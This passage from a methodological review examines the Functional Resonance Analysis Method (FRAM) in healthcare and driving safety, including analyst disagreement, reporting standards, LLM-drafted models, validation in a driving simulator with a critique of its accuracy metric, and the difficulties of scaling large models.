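An analyst using reflexive FRAM treats each interview as one person's view of the work at one moment, and uses functions and couplings as a framework for interpreting it. Sujan and colleagues classify their own study of deteriorating surgical patients as reflexive FRAM. They argue that several different accounts of the same ward can be reasonable, and that a difference between analysts does not necessarily make either analysis worse. But analysts have to examine how their own assumptions and values shaped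 their account.

The defence rightly rejects a single standard for all FRAM studies, but an analyst who claims the freedom of the reflexive approach cannot also present the model as an objective description of the hospital. Many analysts seem not to have chosen between the two approaches. *The functional resonance analysis method in healthcare* (Lounsbury, Pickup and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that most were unclear about what kind of knowledge they claimed to produce, which makes them hard to compare. If analysts do not state which approach they took, readers cannot tell whether a second analyst's different model would count against theirs. Sujan and colleagues add that there is no hard division between the approaches and that one study may combine elements of both.

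How well these replies work depends on what the analysis is for. Suppose the radiology department wants its staff to understand one another's work better, and Meera and Jonas bring their models to a meeting. A radiographer notices that Jonas has left out the software and describes a wrong label from the previous week. A ward doctor says nobody on the ward would know when to telephone. The differences between the models have led to a useful conversation, and a test-retest score would add little. Something similar happened in the study of blood-thinning drugs before heart surgery, where the finished models prompted staff to discuss who was responsible for what. Sujan and colleagues suggest such a discussion may be an intervention in itself.

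But a team can learn something false. If everyone at the meeting accepts Jonas's belief that the ward doctor would telephone, the department may leave the night reader's instructions unchanged. Staff may also be able to have a good conversation without a FRAM model. Sujan and colleagues say of the dental study that it is unclear whether just asking dentists what stopped them from applying varnish would have led to similar recommendations.

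Suppose the hospital's safety board has to decide whether the sorting software may set the reading order without a human check. Based on Meera's analysis, the board would probably require a radiologist to glance at every unread head scan before going home. Based on Jonas's, it might approve the software as it is. The board can't accept both analyses as legitimate, because whether wrong labels delay the reading of bleeds is a question of fact. If it has commissioned only one analysis, the patients' safety may depend on which analyst it hired.

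The board cannot rely on the reflexive defence. An honest account of Jonas's assumptions would help, because somebody might question his decision to treat the software as equipment, but it would not tell the board whether he was right. The computational approach fits this use, but it comes with an untested expectation that analysts will largely agree. The argument against test-retest is at its weakest here, because the board needs to know how far the result depends on the analyst. The board could commission two independent analyses and investigate every dangerous combination that either found. That would cost roughly twice as much, and two analysts with similar training could still overlook the same thing.

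An analysis made for learning can later be used for a stricter purpose. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the model of blood-thinning treatment could become a reference for investigating later incidents at the hospitals concerned. An investigator might then use it to judge whether a nurse had worked in the normal way. An omission from the model that did no harm in a team discussion could then lead to an unfair judgement of the nurse.

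### Reporting standards

Most proposed remedies concern what analysts should write down. Luijcks and colleagues offer their data extraction form as a checklist for future studies, and want analysts to say which steps they carried out and why they left out any others. They would also reserve the word "variability" for variation in performance, as FRAM intends. Sujan and colleagues favour a structured reporting guideline, provided it leaves room for different uses of the method. Slater proposes a standard reporting tool in *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM*, mainly because he thinks practitioners lack support and that the coexistence of the computational and reflexive readings may have contributed to uneven use.

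A checklist would make disagreements easier to find. If Meera and Jonas both had to list the items they considered as functions but rejected, anyone comparing their reports would see the software on Jonas's list. The checklist would make them agree only if it also restricted their choices, for instance by requiring a separate function for any software that ranks or selects cases. Such rules would make models more alike, but they would remove some of the flexibility that FRAM's users value and could make analysts agree on a poor description.

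Nobody has shown that better reporting leads to better analysis. Lounsbury and colleagues call for guidelines too, but they want studies to test whether stating one's assumptions improves a FRAM analysis. A reporting standard could help supply the missing reliability evidence with little extra work if it required two analysts to model part of the system separately and publish their disagreements before resolving them. The 18 healthcare studies in which two or more authors did independent analyses presumably had such disagreements, but only one of the 68 mentioned a reliability assessment.

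Software may make it easier to compare models. Grabbe and Du (2025) argue that existing FRAM programs often lack a convenient way to analyse and evaluate a model's characteristics, and are developing a tool to do this. Counts of functions and couplings would quickly show that two models differ in size or shape, but someone would still have to read both to find out whether they give conflicting accounts of the work.

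### Models drafted by language models

Since 2024, researchers have also published work on using large language models to draft FRAM models. Slater's *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM’s to Generate Initial System Models* describes how an analyst can enter a plain-language description of a process and get back a file that opens in the FRAM Model Visualiser. The worked examples on Functional Resonance (2025), the method's official website, are making a cup of tea and preparing a ferry for departure. If many analysts started from the same software and instructions, their models might well become more alike.

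In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (2024), Sujan, Slater and Crumpton tried this on the emergency CT pathway in an English hospital, a process close to the invented example. They gave Google Bard the first and last functions and asked for the main ones in between. Its first draft had eight functions, but none of them moved the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. A researcher who knew the pathway pointed out the gap, and Bard added three functions for requesting the transfer, assigning a porter and moving the patient. Many aspects weren't connected to a matching aspect of another function, and a considerable number still weren't after the researchers told Bard to fix them.

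Bard's description of variability was plausible but emphasised errors, misunderstandings and failures to follow protocol. It did not bring out that radiologists have to choose between assessing new requests and finishing the reports already waiting, a trade-off the researchers considered important. When the researchers asked Bard to criticise its own model as an experienced radiographer would, it made useful points about staff shortages and scheduling being less orderly than the diagram implied.

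The researchers used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 for their other case, the movement of aircraft on the ground at an airport, and got 14 functions. They had little expertise in air traffic control, and they warn that an analyst who does not know the work may miss gaps in such a draft. They used each program on only one of the two cases and were not trying to measure performance, so their results don't show whether a second draft would have resembled the first.

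Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini by asking each to carry out a FRAM analysis on its own, as well as an analysis by another hazard method. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept more closely to the requested format. Both programs failed to reason about the system as a whole and did not build on their own earlier answers. Much more capable models have come out since, so many of these faults, such as unconnected aspects, have probably become rarer or easy to correct.

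A better language model would still have only what the analyst had told it about a particular hospital and what people have written about hospitals in general. It would have no information that the night reader in this department opens only scans marked urgent unless somebody had found that out and included it. Shared drafts also complicate any test of agreement. If Meera and Jonas both started from a draft that left out the sorting software, they might both overlook the software, and their models would match more closely than if they had worked alone. A researcher could avoid this by giving the same transcripts to several people and several language models separately, then comparing the dangerous combinations each found. Language models can produce repeated drafts quickly, so a small version of the missing reliability study would now require little more than the human analysts' time.

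## Checking a FRAM model against reality

Even if Meera and Jonas had produced identical models of the radiology department, both could be wrong, because they might have overlooked the same habit of the night reader. Only comparing the models with the hospital itself would show this. FRAM users have several ways to do this, but most of them test less than they seem to.

### Well formed and right

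Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verifying a FRAM model means checking that it follows the method's rules, while validating it means checking that it describes the system accurately enough for its purpose. For example, a model in which the night reader opens every scan could follow all the rules and still be wrong about this hospital, where the night reader opens only scans marked urgent.

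Grabbe and colleagues consider three kinds of validity for FRAM. Construct validity is the soundness of the theory behind the method, which holds that outcomes arise from combinations of ordinary variability. Content validity is how credible the model's functions and couplings are to people who know the work. Predictive validity is the extent to which the model's predicted effects later occur. A radiologist could confirm much of the hospital model's content from memory, but testing its predictions would require finding out what happens to wrongly labelled scans on busy afternoons.

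Grabbe and colleagues treat FRAM's construct validity as largely settled, provided analysts apply the method properly, because FRAM rests on systems theory and has many users. Systems theory supports the general idea that interactions matter. But FRAM's popularity is weak evidence that variability combines in the way the method describes, since analysts may like it because its diagrams are helpful.

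They also argue that researchers can validate only an instantiation, not the model as a whole. A successful test on ordinary weekday afternoons would not cover a night when the sorting software is down or the weeks after its supplier updates it.

### What software can check

*The FRAM Model Interpreter*, a page by the FRAM user community FRAMily, describes the Interpreter, a free program Hollnagel wrote to step through a model under specified conditions. The program works out which potential couplings become active and so how the activity could unfold. A basic version now comes with the FRAM Model Visualiser. According to Grabbe and colleagues, the Interpreter checks for loose aspects, functions that feed their output straight back to themselves, and mutually inconsistent relations between functions.

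The Interpreter can therefore catch faults that the Visualiser's red rings miss. Suppose an analyst makes the patient's confirmed identity a precondition of "read the scan", then adds a function, "confirm the identity", that takes the finished report as its input. Every aspect is coupled to another, so no red ring appears, but neither function can start until the other has finished. Stepping through the model in the Interpreter would expose this deadlock. A real radiologist would probably read the scan anyway, so finding the deadlock would help the analyst correct the model but wouldn't show how the hospital works.

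Grabbe and colleagues review work by Yang and Tian, who applied model checking and theorem proving to FRAM and later used model checking in developing an air traffic management system. A model checker explores every state that a formal model can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. For the hospital, the requirement might be that a radiologist reads every scan showing a bleed within an hour. The checker could find a sequence of late images, a wrong label and a shift change that an analyst tracing couplings by hand had missed. But if the analyst has wrongly assumed that the night reader opens every scan, the checker could prove that the model meets the requirement even though the hospital doesn't.

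### Asking people who know the work

The most common way to validate a FRAM model is to show it to the people it describes. In the healthcare review by Luijcks and colleagues, 40 of the 68 studies mentioned validating their diagrams with stakeholders, and 28 used workshops or meetings. Other studies used interviews, surveys, audits or scenarios, or reported only "testing".

Such a review can reveal missing functions, wrong couplings and tasks assigned to the wrong person. Luijcks, Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, modelled how two Dutch university hospitals manage blood-thinning drugs before and after surgery. When clinicians reviewed the model based on guidelines, they found that it did not always distinguish who was responsible for a task from who carried it out, because the documents usually named only the responsible party.

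Two professionals per hospital checked the model of everyday work in a one-hour video call, which also had to include an explanation of FRAM. All participants found the diagrams hard to understand. For the groups that discussed improvements, the researchers replaced the hexagons with a simplified picture that ran from left to right. People who don't yet understand the notation may well approve a diagram because they see nothing obviously wrong with it, so their failure to object to a coupling is poor evidence that it is right.

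Even fluent readers can only compare the model with what they know. The radiologists could confirm that they work down the list in the order given, but they may never have learned what happened to scans left unread at five o'clock. They would also struggle to judge a combination of events that none of them has seen. Stakeholder review therefore supports content validity, but it provides much less support for the predictions an analyst makes in step three.

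### Comparing a model with accident reports

Accident reports offer evidence that doesn't depend on the memories of the people in the room. Grabbe and colleagues describe a study by Bridges, Corballis and Hollnagel of hunting accidents in which hunters failed to identify their target. Bridges and colleagues turned accident reports into small FRAM models and used these to check the logic of their overall model. If an accident had depended on a coupling missing from the overall model, the comparison should have revealed it.

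*The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety* (Grabbe, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that Hollnagel helped to examine, describes a similar comparison for a model of overtaking on a rural road. The model reflected the most common known causes of drivers' overtaking accidents. But Grabbe found little or no knowledge of what drivers do that keeps overtaking safe, and no task-level data on highly automated cars, so the comparison was possible only for human failures. FRAM's main promise is to explain success as well.

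Accident reports also can't show that a model predicts dangers that don't exist. If the hospital model contained twenty dangerous combinations and three had led to reported accidents, the other seventeen might be real dangers that have not yet caused harm, or they might be mistakes. Comparing the model with the reports is an even weaker test if the analyst read them before drawing the model, because the known causes are bound to appear in it.

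### Whether anything improved

Another possible test is to carry out the recommendations and see whether the work improves. Sujan and colleagues report that three of their five hospital and dental cases had no data on actual improvement. In one of the three, a study of blood sampling in Scottish hospitals, five managers rated seven proposed changes by how much they thought each would increase resilience. The hospitals never fully implemented or evaluated the changes, because staff left and senior managers' priorities shifted.

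The dental researchers went somewhat further by building their findings into a toolkit and surveying 45 dentists who worked through it. The dentists found it acceptable and useful, but they were paid to take part, and no controlled trial tested whether the toolkit led to more children receiving fluoride varnish. The neurosurgery team evaluated its changes in separate studies with the Resilience Analysis Grid, a tool for mapping an organisation's performance over time.

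The Dutch study by Luijcks and colleagues is a rare attempt to test changes that came out of a FRAM project. For six weeks, a surgeon and an anaesthetist met a week before each operation to review the patient's treatment and medication, with a pharmacist at one hospital and a planner at the other. Pharmacy assistants also called patients a week before admission instead of a day before. The researchers recorded whether the meetings led to corrections in the patients' medication lists, and also used questionnaires and interviews. Staff at the first hospital were more positive than those at the second, where two people did not reply to the interview invitation.

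This is good evidence that a FRAM project can produce changes that hospitals can try, but weaker evidence about the model. Both hospitals introduced the changes, so neither could serve as a comparison, and the researchers deliberately left out the later steps in which analysts assess variability and its effects. Staff might also have thought of telephoning patients earlier without a FRAM diagram. A faulty model can still produce a useful recommendation, and if a recommendation fails, the reason may be that nobody had time to carry it out rather than a flaw in the model.

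### A direct test in a driving simulator

Grabbe and colleagues tested a FRAM model's predictions by changing the output of one function and looking for changes in other functions. If the model was right, outputs directly coupled to the altered function should vary more than usual, and the others should stay within their normal range. They used this method because a FRAM model has no absolute output, such as a number of accidents per year, to compare with records.

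Their model of overtaking on a rural road had 285 functions, 210 of them in the foreground. They manipulated two foreground functions, driving the lead vehicle (the car to be overtaken) and driving the oncoming vehicles. They tested 28 functions carried out by the overtaking driver for the lead-vehicle manipulation and 15 for the oncoming-vehicle manipulation.

Forty drivers took part in a simulator built around the body of a BMW. In the basic scenario, each followed a car travelling at 80 km/h along a straight 2.5-kilometre road in dry, sunny weather and tried to overtake it. Oncoming cars approached at 100 km/h, leaving gaps that were first 10 seconds long and later 12. The researchers manipulated the lead car by making it brake and accelerate abruptly and weave about. They also raised the speed of the oncoming cars to 120 km/h, which shortened the gaps to about 8.3 and 10 seconds.

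Each driver completed nine runs, three in each of three environments: the basic scenario, one with a truck in place of the lead car, and one with rain and fog. In each environment, one run had no manipulation, one had an erratic lead vehicle and one had faster oncoming traffic. Half the drivers also saw a countdown in the head-up display, which ran out as the fourth gap passed and was meant to put them under time pressure.

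For some functions, such as keeping in lane, the researchers used measurements from the simulator. For others, such as judging the lead vehicle's speed, they asked the drivers after each run to rate the timing and precision of what they had done. They then decided whether each function's output had changed:

1. From the runs without manipulation, they calculated the average for each function and a 95% confidence interval around it. They treated the distance from the average to the edge of the interval as ordinary fluctuation.
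2. For each driver, they took the difference between the manipulated run and the matching run without manipulation, and ignored whether it was positive or negative.
3. If the average of these differences was significantly larger than the ordinary fluctuation, they counted the output as changed.

### Results in the basic scenario

The published results for drivers without a countdown give these counts:

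| Result | Model's prediction | Observation | Lead vehicle | Oncoming vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Change | Change | 22 | 5 |
| False alarm | Change | No change | 1 | 3 |
| Miss | No change | Change | 5 | 4 |
| Correct rejection | No change | No change | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | 28 | 15 |

The model's accuracy, the share of its predictions that were right, was 79% (22 of 28) for the lead vehicle and 53% (8 of 15) for the oncoming vehicles. Its hit rate, the share of changed functions that it had predicted would change, was 81% for the lead vehicle and 56% for the oncoming vehicles. Grabbe and colleagues had set 70% as sufficient for both measures, so they judged the model predictively valid in the basic scenario for the lead vehicle but not for the oncoming vehicles.

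The favourable verdict on the lead vehicle doesn't hold up well, because almost every function changed whether or not the model predicted it would. The model predicted a change in 23 functions, and 22 of them changed, but so did all five functions in which it predicted no change. For instance, drivers following an erratic car checked the road behind them differently, although the model had no coupling that would lead an analyst to expect this.

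The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well predictions separate the functions that changed from those that did not. With H for hits, FA for false alarms, M for misses and CR for correct rejections, the formula is:

(H × CR − FA × M) ÷ √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 if the predictions are unrelated to what happened, and −1 if every prediction is wrong. Grabbe and colleagues did not report it, but their counts give values close to zero for both the lead vehicle and the oncoming vehicles. For the lead vehicle it is (22 × 0 − 1 × 5) ÷ √(23 × 27 × 1 × 5), or about −0.09, and for the oncoming vehicles it is (5 × 3 − 3 × 4) ÷ √(8 × 9 × 6 × 7), or about 0.05.

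A comparison with a very simple rule leads to the same conclusion. Predicting a change in every function, which requires no knowledge of driving, would have been more accurate than the model for both the lead vehicle (27 of 28 predictions correct, or 96%) and the oncoming vehicles (9 of 15, or 60%).

Grabbe and colleagues knew that other researchers recommend the Matthews coefficient for such tests, but considered it too harsh for a complex model with a wide scope. They also wanted to give more weight to hits because their test contained many more predictions of change than of no change. They chose accuracy as more appropriate "to obtain a high validity score", which is a poor reason because a test is useful only if a bad model can fail it. To their credit, they reported that the model had identified none of the unchanged functions for the lead vehicle, and they published the result for every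 function, so anyone can redo the calculation.

### Trucks, rain and time pressure

The same published results allow a comparison with the simple rule in all six conditions:

| Condition | Lead vehicle: model | Lead vehicle: always predict change | Oncoming vehicles: model | Oncoming vehicles: always predict change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 79% | 96% | 53% | 60% |
| Truck | 75% | 79% | 27% | 47% |
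| Rain and fog | 64% | 82% | 53% | 87% |
| Basic, countdown | 79% | 89% | 47% | 53% |
| Truck, countdown | 79% | 89% | 67% | 73% |
| Rain and fog, countdown | 68% | 71% | 53% | 33% |

The simple rule did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Across all 12, 78% of the functions that the model predicted would change did change, but so did 68% of those it predicted would stay the same. For the oncoming vehicles alone, the two figures were 58% and 60%. The comparisons are not independent, because the same drivers and functions recur, but they don't suggest that the basic scenario was an unlucky exception.

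Accuracy can also be similar across conditions even when the results for individual functions differ widely. For the oncoming vehicles, the model was 53% accurate both in the basic scenario and in rain and fog, yet a third of the functions changed category, for instance from a correct rejection to a miss. With a truck ahead, more than half did so. Grabbe and colleagues concluded that analysts would have to adapt the model whenever conditions changed, which they thought unsurprising because new conditions mean a new instantiation.

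The results for time pressure are harder to interpret. When asked afterwards, drivers with a countdown did not clearly report feeling more pressed than the others. The researchers suggest that this was because missing the deadline had no consequences. Almost all the drivers with a countdown tried to overtake in time, so it did affect their behaviour, but the experiment provides little evidence about how stress affects the model's accuracy.

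### How far the test is at fault

The test had serious faults, so the poor score does not necessarily mean the model is poor. One fault is that the model predicted no change for only five functions for the lead vehicle and seven for the oncoming vehicles. Wherever the model predicts a change, the simple rule gives the same answer, so these few functions decide which of them scores higher. For the lead vehicle, only one function stayed the same, so at least four of the model's five predictions of no change had to be wrong, and it could not have scored higher than the rule.

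The choice of functions also affects the score. Grabbe and colleagues could test only some of the functions that should have stayed the same, and all of them belonged to the overtaking driver. If they had added 20 functions remote from the lead vehicle's driving, and the model had correctly predicted no change in all 20, its accuracy would have risen from 79% to 88% and its Matthews coefficient from −0.09 to 0.76. The simple rule's accuracy would have dropped to 56%. But the model would have been no better at difficult predictions, because the 20 added ones would have been easy.

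A more basic fault is how the researchers decided that an output had changed. Each driver did only one run without manipulation in each environment, so nobody knows how much the same driver would have varied on a repeat run. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future studies repeat these runs at least once. They didn't do so themselves because the session was already long.

Ignoring the sign of the differences makes this problem worse. If one driver passes 5 km/h faster on the second run and another passes 5 km/h slower, the average change is zero, but the average absolute difference is 5 km/h. The average absolute difference is above zero whenever drivers vary at all, so the researchers needed a realistic estimate of ordinary variation to compare it with.

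The confidence interval does not show how much a driver's speed normally varies from run to run. Suppose the passing speeds of 20 drivers average 100 km/h, with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The usual 95% confidence interval for that average extends about 4.7 km/h on either side. Suppose also that each driver's own speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 7 km/h. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, two runs by the same driver will differ by about 7.9 km/h on average, even without any manipulation. The test would probably count this as a change. With 80 drivers, the interval would be about half as wide, although each driver's speed would vary just as much.

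This may be why 27 of the 28 functions appeared to change when the lead vehicle drove erratically. If some of those changes were ordinary variation, some of the 22 hits were really false alarms and some of the five misses were correct rejections. The error could have made the model look better or worse than it is, so the experiment no longer supports calling the model valid, though it doesn't show that the model is useless.

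The drivers' ratings add another uncertainty. The researchers multiplied a score for timing, from 1 for too early to 7 for not at all, by a score for precision, from 1 for precise to 7 for imprecise. A precise judgement made too late (5 × 1) therefore gets the same score as one made too early and slightly less precise than "acceptable" (1 × 5). A driver could switch from one to the other without changing the result.

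Even without these faults, the experiment would not have tested FRAM's central claim, because the researchers altered one function at a time and functional resonance is a combination of variations. They point out that an output may change only when several upstream functions vary together, so a coupling can be real even if altering one function has no visible effect. Testing every combination would be impractical.

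They also argue that testing direct couplings is enough, because if A affects D and D affects F, then A affects F. This may not be true when people adjust to one another. A late scan may delay the reading, and a delayed reading may delay treatment, but a late scan has no effect on treatment if the radiologist stays ten minutes longer to finish the list.

### Calibrating the model instead

Grabbe and colleagues conclude that analysts can use their procedure to calibrate a FRAM model but not to validate it. They define calibration as choosing a few interesting functions, seeing where the model's predictions fail and refining that part of the model. In the basic scenario, they would revise the couplings to 13 functions, six for the lead vehicle and seven for the oncoming vehicles. They consider the approach unsuitable for final decisions on whether to approve a safety-critical design.

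This limit is sensible, and the failed predictions could well be useful. For example, a driver behind a weaving car may have less attention for the mirror. An analyst who had left out that coupling could add it to the model and ask drivers about it.

But a calibrated model needs to be tested on new data. Adding couplings for the five misses would raise the accuracy for the lead vehicle in the basic scenario to 27 out of 28, only because the analyst had already seen the answers. Two of the five, checking the road behind and checking for a safe distance to merge, did not change in the truck condition without a countdown. The original model predicted this correctly, so the new couplings would turn two correct rejections into false alarms.

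Grabbe later tried to check the whole overtaking model without further driving experiments. He compared five versions of the scenario: one with only human drivers, three with automation in the overtaking car, the oncoming car or both, and one in which a driver and an automated system shared control of the overtaking car. He kept the functions and couplings the same, changed the variability ratings and calculated the total for the system. As he had expected, shared control came out as the most stable version and automation of both cars as the least. He took this as further evidence that the model was trustworthy.

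The check could have failed, because interactions between functions might have produced a different order. But his ratings, drawn from earlier interviews, surveys and simulator observations, already gave automation more variability than drivers in perception and thinking, which partly explains the higher total for the versions with more automation. The calculation can show that a model behaves consistently with its author's assumptions, but not that cars on a road would behave the same way.

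Grabbe accepts that FRAM is at least partly tautological, and that observations can only partly refute a model's results. If a wrong label has no effect on when a scan is read, a defender of the hospital model can reply that another function compensated for it. If an unexpected effect appears, the defender can point to an indirect path through several couplings. Either reply may be true, but if both are always available, no result counts against the model. Analysts could avoid this by writing down in advance which result would make them remove a coupling.

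He also argues that a missed effect matters more than a false alarm, because an analyst may overlook a crucial risk. This is often right for safety work, but it doesn't vindicate the simulator results, because somebody who predicts a change everywhere never misses one. Such predictions wouldn't help a hospital decide which of a hundred couplings to watch, and even Grabbe wants a model to balance the two kinds of error.

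### Whether understanding needs prediction

Many FRAM users would reply that this testing is irrelevant because they use FRAM to understand how work is done, not to forecast anything. Human-factors researchers draw a distinction that supports this reply, between analytic methods, which help people understand a system, and evaluative methods, which measure or predict something about it. On this view, construct and content validity may be enough for an analytic method, but an evaluative method also needs predictive validity. Grabbe and colleagues classify FRAM as both, depending on how it is used.

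The reply is strongest when the analysis results in a conversation. If the model shows a radiographer that the night reader opens only urgent scans, she has learned something true and useful without a forecast. Reflexive FRAM aims at this kind of insight. The model still has to be right about the night reader, so it needs at least content validity.

Even the claim that FRAM improves understanding needs evidence. In 2022 Grabbe and colleagues wrote that their model's usefulness for analysis was an open question and would be hard to settle objectively. Grabbe later rated the same kind of usefulness as high and invaluable in his dissertation. By then he had checked whether the model's behaviour was plausible, but not whether people understood overtaking better after working with it. A researcher could test that by giving one group of staff a FRAM model and another an ordinary flow chart, then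 asking both how a wrong label would affect the next shift.

In practice, people usually try to change the work as well as understand it. *FRAM Analysis of Successful Hospital Discharge* (2026) reports a case study in which healthcare professionals discussed a FRAM model of how patients leave hospital. The model made them more aware of how their work depended on that of others, and helped them see what worked and why. But they then went back to a "find and fix" approach, mainly trying to bring everyday work closer to the official version and limit variability instead of strengthening what usually went right. The researchers recommend that someone moderate these discussions.

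A team that decides to limit variability is making a prediction. If the radiology department requires staff to follow the order of the list strictly, it expects fewer delayed readings. It might get more, because radiologists could no longer pick out a scan that worried them. The decision therefore creates a need for predictive validity, even if the analysts set out only to understand the work.

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how easily the department could notice and undo a mistake. It can try a direct telephone line to the reading room for a month and drop the idea if nobody uses it, but it should have far more evidence before letting the sorting software set the reading order unchecked.

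Some predictions are easy to test with existing records. According to the hospital model, a wrong label causes a long delay only when the list is also long. A researcher could sort past scans that showed a bleed into four groups, by whether the label was right or wrong and whether the list was short or long, and compare the waiting times. If wrongly labelled scans waited just as long when the list was short, the model would be wrong that a long delay requires both conditions, even if every function and coupling in it were real.

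The main difficulty would be the small number of cases. If the hospital finds 20 bleeds a week and the software mislabels 3% of them, there will be about 31 wrong labels in a year. If a quarter of these occur on busy afternoons, the group that matters most would contain about eight scans. That might be enough to reveal a delay of several hours, but measuring a smaller delay would take several years of records, or records from several hospitals with the same software and working habits.

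## What happens when models grow large

The invented hospital has only five functions, so a careful reader can find its dangerous combination by eye. Many real models are several times larger. As a model grows, the diagram becomes harder to read, the data take longer to collect, and the combinations of variability become too many to examine. These difficulties grow at different rates, and solving one may do little for the others.

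### How fast the possibilities multiply

In a model with n functions, each function's output could feed five aspects of each of the other n − 1 functions, so there are 5n(n − 1) possible couplings, or 100 for the hospital. Doubling the number of functions roughly quadruples the number of possible couplings.

Combinations of variability grow much faster. An output can arrive with one of three timings and one of three levels of precision, or not arrive at all, which makes ten possible states. So n outputs can combine in 10ⁿ ways, and each extra function multiplies the total by ten.

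| Functions | Possible couplings | Combinations of states | Groups of three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the upper end of Hollnagel's suggested start) | 150 | 3 million | 20 |
| 23 (an average published healthcare diagram) | 2,530 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1,771 |
| 64 (the neurosurgery model) | 20,160 | 1 × 10⁶⁹ | 41,664 |
| 285 (the overtaking model) | 404,700 | 4 × 10³⁰⁷ | 3,817,670 |

Real models use few of their possible couplings. The hospital model uses eight of 100, and most of the other 92 would make no sense. For example, running the reading room doesn't depend on an urgency label. But one of the 92 is the ward doctor's telephone call, which could have got the bleed read the same afternoon. It would link "treat the patient" to the Control aspect of "read the scan".

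An analyst who leaves out a coupling has decided, often without noticing, that it doesn't matter. Spending ten seconds on each possible coupling would take about 17 minutes for the hospital model, seven hours for a model with 23 functions and 56 hours for one with 64. In practice, analysts ask staff what each function needs. This is much quicker, but it reveals only what staff think to mention.

Analysts don't have to work through all 12ⁿ combinations either, because they can follow variability along the couplings and ignore background functions. The number of groups of three functions is a more realistic guide to the work, because it took three variations to leave the bleed unread. At one minute per group, a model with 64 functions would take 694 hours. An analyst could skip most groups because their functions aren't connected, but this is safe only if the model isn't missing an important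 coupling.

### Five hours per function

Patriarca, Falegnami and colleagues (2018), in *Resilience engineering for socio-technical risk analysis*, built the 64-function model to find out how ordinary variation around neurosurgery could lead to harm from the treatment itself. Sujan and colleagues, who include Patriarca, report that collecting the data took 320 person-hours over about two months and involved 23 participants. The researchers studied procedures and checklists, held ten one-hour interviews and observed staff for ten hours. They then interviewed two groups of four and ran a three-hour focus group and the survey of variability.

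The model soon became "overwhelming", and the researchers needed software to interpret it. They kept the full model in the background and showed staff simplified extracts. Complexity caused practical problems in all five cases that Sujan and colleagues examined, including the study of blood-thinning drugs, whose models had only 8 and 10 main functions. So FRAM diagrams become hard to read well before they reach 64 functions.

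The time needed to collect data seems to grow more steadily. The neurosurgery researchers spent 5 hours per function. Damen and colleagues spent 47 hours at each of their two hospitals, or 5.9 hours per main function in Australia and 4.7 in the Netherlands. The close match is partly luck, because the neurosurgery study's 320 hours cover data collection alone, while the 47 hours cover the whole analysis: 7 for a model based on guidelines, 20 for the interviews and accompanying modelling, 15 for the final model and 5 for a staff meeting. The two teams may also have counted hours differently. Still, data collection time seems to rise roughly in proportion to the number of functions.

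At the same rate, a 285-function model would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. A large company designing an automated car could afford that, but a hospital department probably couldn't. Money may not be enough, because a larger model usually involves more departments. Sujan and colleagues also found it hard to get access to all the relevant people and places.

As functions are added, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the hours needed to describe them, so a team with time to describe 64 functions may still be unable to examine how they interact. Large models are also harder to test. In the driving-simulator study, researchers manipulated only two of the model's 285 functions, and the session was already long.

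### Using broader functions

One remedy is to describe the work at several levels of abstraction. In the neurosurgery study, going from 64 functions to 20, then 7, reduced the number of possible couplings from 20,160 to 1,900, then 210. The researchers used a grid that separates functions by level of abstraction and by agent (the person, department or organisation responsible). A reader can start with the broad functions, then look at the details of one part.

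However, a broad function can hide the interaction the analyst is looking for. Suppose the hospital combined "take the scan", "sort the scans by urgency" and "read the scan" into a single function, "provide a scan report". The model would no longer show the late scan, the wrong label or the radiologist's long list. It would show only that reports sometimes arrive late, which the ward doctor already knew.

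Even with grouping, analysts still have to collect the details. They can avoid that work by using only broad functions from the start, as the dental researchers did, but then they have no detail to return to. Sujan and colleagues want analysts to be able to zoom in and out through explicit links between levels. They note that few people use the grid so far and that researchers still need to find out how well it helps staff understand a model.

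The FRAM Model Visualiser's grouping feature makes zooming easier. *Introducing Hierarchical Grouping in the FRAM Model Visualizer Sandbox* gives the example of a Formula 1 pit stop, in which "remove tyre" expands into lifting the car, positioning the wrench, engaging the wheel nut and loosening it. A team could use the collapsed version in a meeting and expand it when somebody asks why the wrench was late.

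Access to the feature may cost money. Its developers released it in the "sandbox" version of the Visualiser, and *The Future Availability of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV) Software* (2025) announced that general access to that version would end in June 2025. The developers now offer tailored versions under contract, while a community version remains free. They had maintained the software for ten years without pay and with little help.

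### Ranking the couplings

Analysts can also leave the model large and choose which parts to discuss. The neurosurgery study ranked couplings by criticality (the probability of resonance) and downstream connections, and the couplings that scored highest on both concerned communication.

Staff then discussed these couplings and agreed on four moments when anyone could call a pause to coordinate: before entering the operating area, before entering the operating room, before starting surgery and after surgery. They also suggested tracking how much time team members spent together, because little time together might indicate poor coordination. Both proposals are specific enough for a hospital to try, and it is hard to see how staff could have chosen where to start from an unranked diagram of 64 functions.

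Ranking functions by their downstream links favours those that supply many others, which is sensible if the aim is to find variability that spreads widely. But it can push a rare, valuable link to the bottom. The ward doctor's occasional telephone call has only one downstream connection, so in a large model it would probably rank too low for anyone to discuss, although it could prevent the worst outcome.

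### Simulating the variability

The criticality scores came from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, had set out the approach using runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. Their example had 24 functions, and three experts supplied the numbers:

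1. The experts scored timing as 1 for on time, 2 for too early, 3 for too late and 4 for not at all. They scored precision from 1 for precise to 4 for wrong, a category the researchers had added. Each function also had a probability distribution over these scores.
2. For each coupling, the experts chose one factor for timing and one for precision. A factor was 2 if the coupling amplified variability in the receiving function, 0.5 if it damped variability and 1 if it had no effect.
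3. They rated how strongly four conditions affected each function: the complexity of the airspace, the state of the controllers, the state of the organisation, and disruptions such as a blackout. These ratings produced a scenario factor between 1 and 4.
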